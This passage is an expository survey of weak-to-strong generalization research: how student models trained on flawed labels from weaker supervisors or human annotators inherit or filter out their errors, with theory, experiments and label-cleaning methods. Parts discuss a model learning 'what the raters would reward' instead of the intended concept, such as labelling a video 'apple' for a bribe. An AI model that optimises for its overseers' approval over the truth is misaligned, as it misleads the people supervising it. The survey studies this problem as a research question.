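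The experiments support a weaker version of this. Students learn to reproduce predictable mistakes, and they continue to do so as labels accumulate. A student that had learned "true, except for these topics" and one that had learned "what my supervisor would say" would make the same mistakes on the tests that Burns and colleagues used, but they would behave differently in new situations. A comment on Davis's dialogue cites an example from a 2015 essay by Paul Christiano, in which a video contains only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that predicts human labels might answer "apple", while one that has learned what apples look like would not. Questions like this would help separate the two explanations, because a student that had learned only a list of exceptions from past mistakes would have no exception for bribes.

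Commenters also disagree about how much of the students' error comes from copying. One estimated from Burns and colleagues' charts that a supervisor was wrong on about 40% of language questions and that the student repeated about 70% of those mistakes. The student would then share the supervisor's mistake on 28% of all questions. Adding the roughly 6% that only the student got wrong gives a total error rate of 34%. The commenter attributed all 28 points to the weak labels and concluded that these labels were already the main obstacle to better performance.

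Another commenter objected that two models often fail on the same hard questions even when both have learned from correct labels. Burns and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. A strong model fine-tuned on correct labels averaged 82% on some of these tasks, so it was wrong 18% of the time without any weak labels. If that error rate applies here, the weak labels account for about 16 of the student's 34 points of error. This is much less than 28, but still nearly half of the total.

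The same objection weakens the finding that larger students share fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. A larger model gets more of the hard questions right, so it would disagree with a small supervisor more often even if no student imitated the supervisor. The trend probably reflects both better knowledge and less imitation, and agreement rates alone can't separate the two.

### Can the prior protect the target?

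Tyre doubts that a model would adopt the rating process early in training. At that stage it may have no detailed representation of how ratings work, while a rule such as "don't hurt people" is simple and fits most of the training data. Davis's Simplicia makes a related argument about the prior, using the example of a small network trained on modular arithmetic. Many functions fit the training examples, and most of them give wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network learns the one that generalizes, so something about networks and their training must favor it.

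Tyre then sees a problem with relying on this, because in the limit every reward is at least as good evidence for "what the raters would reward" as for a straightforward reading of the example. This is the same crossover as before: a prior can favor the target concept at first, but patterned errors eventually outweigh it. The reward-modeling curves are consistent with both parts of Tyre's reasoning. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first, as one would expect if the target was easier to learn, and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors.

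The order isn't guaranteed, however. Students copied errors on the longest examples much sooner than they copied a small model's natural mistakes. How well the target is protected depends on how easily the model can express the errors compared with the target, and the prior may help with one misconception and not with another. A modular arithmetic problem also has a consistent set of correct answers, so nothing in the training data rewards a mistake.

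Simplicia offers a better example for anyone buying labels. A game-playing system learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always at the right edge of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. So few cases were enough because their rewards were correct and favored one concept over the other. A few more ratings from people who share a misconception wouldn't correct the error that misconception causes.

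### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping is a more practical reply. One commenter on Davis's dialogue argues that, with a fixed weak supervisor and increasingly strong students, careful stopping could probably prevent performance from ever getting worse on most tasks. The commenter still expects performance to level off, because training has to end so early. The argument assumes that the student learns the task faster than it learns the errors, and that nobody has trained the model to do badly on purpose.

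Burns and colleagues' results suggest that stopping training early helps, but that raters' own labels are a poor guide to when to stop. On the language tasks, performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.10 lower when the stopping point was chosen by agreement with weak labels than when it was chosen using correct labels.

A developer could watch for the crossover with a small set of correct labels. With 400 reliably checked examples, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large fall but not to find the exact peak.

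### From small models to people

It is unclear whether any of these results apply to human raters. Burns and colleagues warn that the results may be too optimistic, because future models will probably imitate people more easily than these students imitated small models. The finding that larger students copy less could therefore reverse with human supervisors, since a larger model would have learned more about the subject but also more about the raters. The experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt shows how little a strong student may gain when imitation is easy.

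Burns and colleagues also worry that their tasks were too familiar. Language models have probably read many similar questions along with good human answers, which makes the correct concept easier to bring out. They addressed this partly with image models that had never seen category labels in pretraining. Probes on one of these models reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on labels from an older image classifier that was 56.6% accurate, and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The PGR of about 0.42 shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, but the experiment doesn't test whether a student will imitate people.

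Human errors have patterns that randomly flipped labels lack. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) notes that people are more likely to mislabel hard examples, and builds artificial errors that resemble human ones more closely than random flips. These errors harmed models without pretraining more than pretrained models. That is encouraging, but errors concentrated on hard examples are only mildly patterned. Raters who guess on hard questions give a model less to imitate than raters who share a false belief.

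Later work has the same gap between small models and people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges that a strong model could still imitate a weak model's errors when they are easy to learn, and that the weak model's misalignment could spread to the strong one. The paper had no suitable set of malicious human labels with which to test this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, training on biased weak labels does not converge on the target function. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarizes other results in which a student inherits its teacher's errors where the two share features, and weakens them elsewhere.

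Zhu and Kang's corrected database questions show that real human errors can do a lot of harm, but not whether the models had learned to imitate the people who made them. Burns and colleagues suggest a test that would come closer to answering this, in which third-graders label examples for a strong model. The most useful results would come from the largest student models, on questions that children reliably get wrong. If larger models copied fewer of those mistakes, the results with small supervisor models would be much more reassuring. If they copied more, a larger set of children's labels could make the strongest models worse.

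## Which errors a given model inherits from its labels

Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error in the labels and found that students trained on labels with the same error rate could differ greatly in accuracy. Theorists attribute this to the student copying only the errors it can represent. The value of a set of labels therefore depends partly on which student is trained on them.

### Copied errors and filtered errors

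In the simplest case, the student computes a fixed set of numbers, called features, from each input and learns only how much weight to give each one. If it learns by least squares from unlimited examples that the supervisor has scored numerically, it ends up with the weighted sum of its features that comes closest on average to the supervisor's scores.

The supervisor's error then splits into two parts. One is itself a weighted sum of the student's features, and the student reproduces it exactly. The other is uncorrelated with all the features, so the student can't fit it. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a paper on choosing among weak supervisors, gives the result as an exact identity:

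student's risk = clean-label floor + transmitted error

Risk is the mean squared error against the correct scores. The clean-label floor is the risk the student would have if it were trained on correct scores, which is above zero if its features can't fully express the target. The transmitted error is the mean square of the part of the supervisor's error that the student reproduces, and the filtered error is the mean square of the rest. The student's risk is the floor plus the transmitted error, while the supervisor's risk is the transmitted error plus the filtered error. The student therefore has lower risk than its supervisor only when the filtered error is larger than the floor.

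Suppose labelers score answers for truthfulness and overrate popular misconceptions. If one of the student's features tracks how widely people believe a claim, the student copies this error. Now suppose a faulty form adds a point to every answer with an even number of characters and subtracts a point from the others. A student whose features are unrelated to character counts does not learn this error, even though it is systematic.

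In the paper's example, the supervisors' errors lie in two perpendicular directions, with mean squares of 4 and 1, so their average squared error is 5. The student can represent only one of these directions, and its risk is a floor of 2 plus the mean square of the error in that direction. If that direction has the smaller error, the student's risk is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisors' error. If it has the larger error, the student's risk is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

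More labels from the same supervisors would not help, because these figures are already for unlimited examples. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly separates the error from fitting the labels imperfectly, which can shrink to zero as examples accumulate, from the error that the student inherits from its teacher.

Picking the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. Suppose one supervisor has a transmitted error of 1 and no filtered error, and another has a transmitted error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 9. The first has about one-ninth the total error, but its student ends up 1 above the floor, while the second's student ends up 0.01 above it. The ratio between the students' errors above the floor can be arbitrarily large. All the paper's experiments use synthetic data, so it is an open question how often real labelers' accuracy is this misleading.

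The identity changes when training limits how much the student learns, for example by stopping early. If a student learns only half of every score and the correct score is 1, it learns 0.5 from correct labels but 1 from a supervisor whose score is 2. The supervisor's error can cancel out the student's bias, so perfectly accurate labels are not always best for such a student.

### What disagreement with the supervisor reveals

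A student's disagreement with its supervisor can show how much error it has filtered out. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit and prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where all three are mean squared differences. The proof is geometric. The student is the point closest to the supervisor among all the functions it could learn, and the target is also one of those functions. Moving from the student toward the target can't bring it closer to the supervisor, so the angle at the student is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to target is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. With a supervisor's error of 5 and a misfit of 4, the student's error is at most 1.

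The result assumes that the average of any two functions the student could learn is also one it could learn, which holds when training adjusts only the final linear layer. It also assumes a floor of zero. If the floor is higher, the misfit includes correct information that the student can't express as well as mistakes that it filtered out. In the world where the student's risk was 6, the filtered error of 1 and the floor of 2 would give a misfit of 3, if the two are uncorrelated. The formula would then put the risk at no more than 2, well below the actual 6. A more general version by Charikar and colleagues allows for this by adding a term on the order of the square root of the floor. A developer still can't tell whether the labels were wrong just from seeing a student depart from them.

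### Mistakes with correct neighbors

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) analyze classification in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* using a condition called expansion, which requires wrongly labeled examples to have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases. Under this condition, a student that gives most neighbors the same label can't fit the mistakes without also getting some correctly labeled examples wrong. Lang et al. stress that a weak model's mistakes are not random noise, because the model always gives the same example the same label.

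They tested this on film reviews, using a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counted words could copy this rule exactly and gain nothing. Their student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of each review.

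| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Upper bound on student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
| Student's highest error rate in five runs | 4% | 35% |

The theory correctly indicated that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews but might not for positive ones. On reviews that the rule left unlabeled, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%. These results come from one dataset, and the researchers could only estimate expansion because computing it exactly is intractable.

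A shared misconception is a bad case for expansion because the mislabeled examples have few correctly labeled neighbors. If labelers believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, they will mark every paraphrase of that claim as true. A misclick mislabels only one paraphrase, so it still has plenty of correctly labeled neighbors.

### Taking the concept and leaving the answers

Somerstep and colleagues represent a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts and treat weak supervision as the transfer of a prior. The weak labels are useful because they indicate which concept should get more weight. The strong model already has better answers than the labels provide, so it should learn only the concept from them, but ordinary fine-tuning teaches it both the concept and the answers.

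They therefore put some weak labels in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the remaining questions again, and fine-tune it on the new answers. In one test, Llama 2 7B supplied answers in a pirate's voice. GPT-4o then graded the trained GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions from a truthfulness benchmark on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling by the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |
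| Weak labels passed on through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The last method is a stand-in for Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. It kept the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes, but also from learning most of the intended style. On math problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 directly on weak labels often made it worse, and Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak supervision should count as successful only if the student does better than it did before fine-tuning.

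The guarantee that the right concept wins assumes that a biased supervisor's labels have no overlap with any wrong concept. If human labels had an overlap of 0.6 with "true" and 0.7 with "what these people believe", the same calculation would favor the second concept, and its advantage would grow exponentially with the number of examples.

### When more weak labels undo the gain

Limiting the number of labels can keep a model from inheriting some of their errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student with the same features and training rule as its supervisor, trained until it fits every label. The student can still beat the supervisor if the number of weak labels falls in an intermediate range. Below that range the student gets too little signal, and above it the student can reproduce the supervisor's noise.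 Depending on the noise and the data, the useful range may split in two or extend to every set with fewer examples than the student has parameters.

In their analysis, extra labels aren't always harmful. If the student has more features than its supervisor but its feature count is still the tighter limit, more labels only make its estimates more precise. For language models, they cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than its teacher.

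*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that learns its own features. The artificial examples contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with noise. The supervisor can use only the easy signal, so it guesses when an example has only the hard one. The student can learn the hard signal from examples with both, because the supervisor labels those correctly.

When data are scarce, the student mainly memorizes the noise in each example. With 75 labels, it fitted all of them and did about as well as its 85%-accurate supervisor. With 2,000, it also fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, but clearly beat the supervisor.

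When data are abundant, the student learns the signals before it memorizes anything. With 20,000 labels, its accuracy on new examples was nearly perfect early in training, while its answers still differed from the supervisor's mistakes. Oh and colleagues prove that a student stopped at the right moment gives the correct answer even for the mislabeled training examples. Further training undid the correction, and accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below. They observed this decline but did not prove it. Their explanation is that correctly labeled examples have little influence once the student fits them, so the mislabeled ones dominate.

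They saw a similar rise and fall on altered images of handwritten digits, with a fixed number of passes over the data. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. These are averages of five runs that varied by one to four points, so the exact peak is unreliable.

If a student keeps filtering out label errors, better labels can reduce its own error more than proportionally. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, identify conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's error to about a quarter of its previous value. With other stopping times or targets, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

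### Supervisors that make different mistakes

If students copy the errors they can represent, a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's may be more useful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. They measured how similar each supervisor's predictions were to the student's before training, beyond the similarity expected from their accuracies alone. Students gained more when the two models were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for them.

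The students started at 75.1% accuracy on average, learned from supervisors at 79.2%, and reached 82.5%. Goel and colleagues also trained students on correct labels, which brought them to 86.3%, and used those students to work out where the gains came from. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have relied on its own knowledge. On questions where only the supervisor was right, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time, and they attribute these correct answers to new knowledge from the supervisor.

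So weak labels may teach the student something new as well as select a concept it already has. The 42.2% probably overstates how much they teach, since a second student trained on correct labels would also get some of those questions right by chance. The paper also cautions that it shows a correlation, and that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

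### Two worlds with identical labels

A developer needs to know the supervisors' errors to choose labels by what the student will inherit, but unlabeled data can't reveal those errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows this with two worlds that can't be told apart without a correct label. Each answer has three independent properties, *u*, *z* and *v*, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Supervisor 1 scores an answer as 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and supervisor 2 scores it as −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The correct score is ½*u* + *v* in the first world and −½*u* − *v* in the second.

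| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Risk of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 in a mix | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The answers, the supervisors' scores and the trained students are the same in both worlds, but the right decisions are opposite. Training a student on supervisor 1 makes predictions worse in the first world and better in the second. The best mix has a risk of 2 in either world. An even split has a risk of 2.25, and no method without correct scores can guarantee an expected risk less than 0.25 above that of the best mix.

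If you add any function to the target and subtract it from every supervisor's error, the labels stay the same. Comparing supervisors therefore shows how their errors differ but not which errors they share. In the example of 200 answers, the labels fit "true" with ten shared mistakes as well as they fit "what these people believe" with no mistakes.

### What a few clean labels add

Clean labels can supply the missing information, and choosing a mix requires little of it. In the two-world example, the developer only needs to know how the correct score varies with *u*. If those two worlds were the only possibilities, one correct score would be enough to tell them apart, because their scores always have opposite signs.

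In general, the developer has to estimate this relationship by averaging. With *n* randomly chosen clean labels, the expected loss from choosing an imperfect mix is at most

*v*² × *d* / *n*

where *v*² is an upper limit on the mean square of whatever part of a score the developer can't already predict, and *d* measures the number of unresolved directions. These are the ways in which the candidate students differ from one another and about which the developer doesn't yet know what the target looks like. In the example, *v*² is 2.25 and *d* is 1, so ten clean labels guarantee an expected loss below the even split's 0.25, and 100 bring it down to about 0.02.

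With *m* supervisors, *d* is at most *m* − 1, because comparing *m* candidates involves only *m* − 1 independent differences. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, because weak labels have already trained the candidates and the clean labels only determine how to combine them. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Knowing the exact rule that produced each supervisor can reduce *d* further, but nobody has such a rule for human labelers.

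Training on clean labels alone adds more estimation error than mixing weak supervisors, because the error then grows with the effective dimension of the target, roughly the number of directions a learner has to estimate. Suppose that number is 200, the noise variance is 1, and the best mix of four supervisors has a risk 0.5 above the floor. Ignoring smaller terms, mixing is better until the developer has about (200 − 3)/0.5, or 394, clean labels. Beyond that, training on the clean labels alone is better, because the mix's remaining error is larger than the estimation error it avoids.

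Choosing a mix can't remove an error that all the supervisors share. Both supervisors in the two-world example wrongly reward *z*, and their weights must add up to one, so every mix wrongly rewards *z* too. The best mix therefore has a risk of 2, while the student's floor is 1. The developer would have to remove the shared error by correcting the student itself with clean labels, which the analysis doesn't cover.

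A random sample of clean labels can also miss rare problems. If a misconception affects 1% of answers, 100 random answers have a 37% chance of including no example of it. The paper proves that the loss can be much larger when the supervisors differ mainly on rare inputs, even if *d* stays the same. Choosing answers on which the rival concepts disagree made each label more informative earlier, and it seems sensible here too, although the theory covers only random samples.

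### Where fine-tuned language models differ

Most of these results concern students with fixed features. Moniri and Hassani (2025) point out in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that fine-tuning can also change the features, and that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when it did. Sometimes fine-tuning barely changes the features, and linear theory may then be a reasonable approximation.

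When the features change, the student may later learn an error that it filtered out at first. Training rewards any change that improves the fit to the labels, including a new feature that tracks the labelers' mistakes. This could explain why many of Burns and colleagues' students improved at first and later copied their supervisors, though nobody has tested this directly. Changing features can also help. In a nonlinear model that Moniri and Hassani analyze, the student learns an easy, task-specific component from its teacher and keeps a harder component from pretraining that the teacher couldn't learn. This is close to selection as defined here.

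The exact formulas also rely on squared error and a student that responds linearly to its labels. Training on a mix of two supervisors' labels then gives the same result as averaging two separately trained students, so a developer can compare any number of mixes without further training. For a language model whose features change, each mix could require a new training run, and the guarantee on the number of clean labels no longer applies.

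## Annotator disagreement, and the errors it cannot reveal

Clean labels can show which errors a model would inherit, but most developers have few clean labels. They are more likely to have labels for the same example from several people, called annotators. Plank (2022) argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake, because some questions have several plausible answers. How a developer should handle a disagreement depends on its cause.

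### Four causes and their remedies

Some disagreements come from slips, such as misclicks and lapses of attention. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true once and false another time. Averaging works well against slips. If three annotators each independently slip on 5% of true-or-false questions, their majority vote is wrong on only about 0.7%.

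Differences in skill are more stable. In another example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator with medical knowledge judges a claim about vitamin D correctly twice, while a second annotator gets it wrong both times. A plain average gives both annotators the same weight. Weighting annotators by reliability is better, as is training or replacing the weaker ones.

Unclear instructions can divide even careful, skilled annotators. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) mentions the phrase "Berlin decided", in which "Berlin" could be a location or an organization. If the instructions don't cover cities that stand for governments, a majority vote records only which reading more annotators chose. The developer should add a rule and collect new labels.

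Annotators who understand clear instructions and pay full attention can also disagree because their values or readings differ, for instance about whether a joke is offensive. Adding annotators or lengthening the instructions won't show that one side is mistaken. The developer can keep several answers or openly choose whose judgment the model should follow.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers. The problems they list also include examples that lack the information an annotator needs, and the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system answering a question about human preferences.

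Giving annotators the same examples again after a few weeks helps to separate these causes. Slips tend to disappear the second time, while gaps in knowledge, misread instructions and personal values mostly remain. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check. Mistaking the cause can also hurt annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe a case in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large groups of annotators, although unclear instructions or unanswerable examples were a likelier cause.

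### How common each cause is

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation by having annotators review their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

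Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (15%) were errors by this standard. In one obvious slip, an annotator labeled a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia but gave an explanation about a speaker who doesn't understand. The average number of distinct labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two thirds of the variation beyond a single label survived the review. But the researchers drew the pairs from a collection already known to divide annotators, so the share of errors may differ in ordinary data.

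Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, found a similar mix in a much smaller sample. Three annotators described what Reddit comments implied, then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments. They had agreed on 38% of the comments when asked whether the comment made a claim about someone's situation, qualities or behavior. They attributed their disagreement to an error on 11%, a choice between answers that were all correct on 23%, and a matter of perspective on 15%. The other 13% included disagreements they couldn't explain in any of these ways. Across the eight questions they reviewed, the share of comments with only an error ranged from 2% to 21%.

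The most relevant figures for training chatbots come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It studied two datasets in which annotators compared or scored pairs of chatbot responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The table gives the most common causes, and one disagreement can have several.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
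|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotator error. Their evidence for ruling out error is weaker, because their list of causes has no category for slips. The category "Mistakes in a response" refers to the chatbot's mistakes, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. Researchers can usually find a sensible reason for a preference after the fact, even if the annotator clicked the wrong button. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets.

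### When a majority vote fits nobody

Suppose three annotators mark chatbot answers as good or bad. One counts an answer as good if it is accurate, another if it is polite, and the third if it is brief. Each applies their own concept perfectly. The majority label is "good" for any answer with at least two of the three properties, which includes a false answer that is polite and brief but not an accurate one that is rude and long.

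If each property holds for half of the answers, independently of the others, the majority label differs from each annotator's own label on a quarter of them. Training on these labels favors the concept "has at least two of the three properties", which nobody wanted. Hiring 300 annotators in the same proportions would produce the same labels.

A strict guideline removes the disagreement. If the developer tells everyone to mark an answer as good when it is accurate, kappa between any two annotators rises from 0 to 1. It would have risen just as much if the developer had told them to mark polite answers as good. The guideline makes the labels consistent by imposing one reading, so its value depends on whether that reading is the target concept.

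Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had faced this choice with trial transcripts. The researcher's team was coding sexual stereotypes of women, and lawyers' interruptions made it hard to decide whether to code an exchange once or three times. The team coded longer passages, partly because this improved agreement. Their data therefore did not record how often a lawyer repeated a claim, although repetition affects how people interpret it.

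Keeping the annotators' labels separate preserves more information. A model could learn all three concepts in the example and leave the choice between them until later. But Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models lose this information even when trained on every annotator's label. The models favored one response about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. A model that instead predicted a range of scores was better at identifying the pairs that divided annotators.

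### Estimating who is reliable

When annotators share a concept but differ in skill, a developer can estimate their reliability without any correct labels. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It usually starts by treating the majority labels as correct and counting how often each annotator gives each answer for each supposedly correct label. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each label is correct:

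P(correct label is *k*) ∝ *p*(*k*) × *π*₁(*k*, *y*₁) × *π*₂(*k*, *y*₂) × …

Here *p*(*k*) is the overall share of examples with correct label *k*, and *π*ᵢ(*k*, *y*ᵢ) is the rate at which annotator *i* answers *y*ᵢ when *k* is correct. The new probabilities give better estimates of the rates, and the two steps alternate until the values converge.

Suppose one annotator is 90% accurate and two are 60% accurate on balanced true-or-false questions. If the first says "true" and the others say "false", the odds for "true" are 9 × (2/3)², or 4:1. A method that uses these odds follows the better annotator and is 90% accurate, whereas a majority vote is 79% accurate.

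Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while they fine-tune the language model. They assume that an annotator either gives the answer the model would give or guesses at random among *K* options:

P(annotator *i* answers *y*) = *β*ᵢ × P(model answers *y*) + (1 − *β*ᵢ)/*K*

Training adjusts the model and each annotator's reliability *β*ᵢ together. Suppose an annotator chooses one of two options, and the model gives that option a probability of 10%. If *β*ᵢ is 0.9, the label has 64% of the influence it would have in ordinary fine-tuning. If *β*ᵢ is 0.1, the label has 2% of that influence, because under the formula it was probably a guess.

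The tests covered personal attacks and toxicity in Wikipedia comments, sentiment in film reviews, and emotions in Reddit comments. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model trained on all the available labels for each example.

| Training labels | Attacks | Toxicity | Reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, equal weight | 84.6% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 86.7% | 61.6% |
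| Dawid and Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% | 88.6% | 60.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.3% | 61.5% |
| Correct labels | 96.3% | 74.4% | 90.8% | 70.2% |

REALM also works when each example has only one label, which makes a majority vote impossible. On personal attacks, it reached 92.4% with single labels, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are probably larger than most developers would see, because the researchers used only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. The emotion annotators were about equally good, so weighting them didn't help, and results stayed almost nine points below those from training on correct labels.

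In simulations, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method favored the inaccurate majority, which led to 19% accuracy on a set of four-option science questions, worse than guessing. REALM reached 57%.

REALM's success in these simulations can't come from the labels alone. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, the two bad annotators chose the wrong option 90% of the time. A model that reversed every answer and treated those two as reliable would have fitted the labels better. Yet the largest model reached 76% accuracy with REALM, against 26% with ordinary fine-tuning and 78% with correct labels. The pretrained model probably already leaned toward the correct answers, so its predictions matched the good annotator early in training, and REALM had to identify that annotator before the wrong labels overwrote what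 the model had learned. When the researchers made the reliability estimates adjust much more slowly, the mid-sized model's accuracy on PIQA fell from 66% to 41%.

### Filtering labels with a model's activations

The method in *Trust Functions* scores individual labels instead of annotators. A weak model answers questions, and a small network uses the weak model's activations at the end of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The network learns to do this from a dataset with correct labels, such as exam questions, and then scores answers to questions from other datasets. A stronger student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

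On multiple-choice questions, one weak model was right about half the time, but 98% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. Within each task, the students in the table trained on the same number of examples.

| Student and task | Untrained | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, multiple choice | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
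| Qwen3-14B, multiple choice | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition math | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Filtering added six points for OLMo2-13B on multiple-choice questions but only one for Qwen3-14B, which had learned nearly as much from unfiltered labels. In math, unfiltered labels already produced most of the gain, which is less surprising given the coin-flip results with an earlier Qwen model.

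Qwen3-14B did better at chess when trained on filtered weak labels than on correct ones, so the filter must have done more than remove errors. It favored easier puzzles, but random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9% accuracy. The researchers also kept the filtered puzzles and replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, which changed about 5% of the labels. Accuracy was 43.6%, almost the same as with the filtered weak labels. Most of the advantage over ordinary correct labels therefore came from which puzzles the filter selected. Some of the "wrong" moves were also good, and a chess engine often rated them above the official solution.

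A developer still has to decide how strict the filter should be. *Trust Functions* suggests checking a small sample from the new task and adding a safety margin to the error rate among the *n* checked labels that pass:

upper limit on the error rate = observed error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*))

where *δ* is the acceptable chance that the true rate is higher. With 500 checked labels and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so to stay under 10% errors the developer needs an observed rate of at most 4.5%. In a test with a 10% target, this rule kept 16% of the labels, and their error rate stayed below the target. The guarantee applies to a threshold chosen in advance and needs a correction if the developer tries many.

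The network worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The researchers also leave noisy human labels to future work. A developer can't read activations from human annotators, so they would have to run a model on the same examples and use its activations to judge the labels.

### Replacing doubtful examples

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) replace doubtful examples instead of discarding them. They split a set of unreliable demonstrations, which are sample responses for the model to imitate, in half and fine-tune one model on each half. Each model then writes new responses to the prompts in the other half, so it can't repeat a flawed response it has memorized.

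An unreliable judge, either a small model or a person in a hurry, compares the old and new responses. The new response replaces the old one if the judge prefers it. With the small models, at most 15% of the set can change per round. The researchers then fine-tune the original pretrained model on the revised set and repeat the process.

Developers more often use such comparisons for preference training, which makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Ye and colleagues tested DPO, a common form of preference training, on math, database queries and safe instruction following. When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, DPO improved the model little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings with small models as judges.

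DPO penalizes moving far from the starting model. With a small penalty, the model learned the judge's mistakes, and with a large one, it couldn't unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations. Refinement avoids both problems because each round starts again from the pretrained model, and a bad comparison can add at most one bad response to the training set. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were perfectly reliable.

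Ye and colleagues say that the training set improves as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. This is true only if the new responses are at least as good as the old ones overall. Suppose the new response is right and the old one wrong on 15% of prompts, and the reverse on 10%. A judge with 60% accuracy makes 9 good replacements and 4 bad ones per 100 prompts. If the new response is better on only 10% of prompts and worse on 20%, the same judge makes 6 good replacements and 8 bad ones. To improve the training set in that case, a judge would have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

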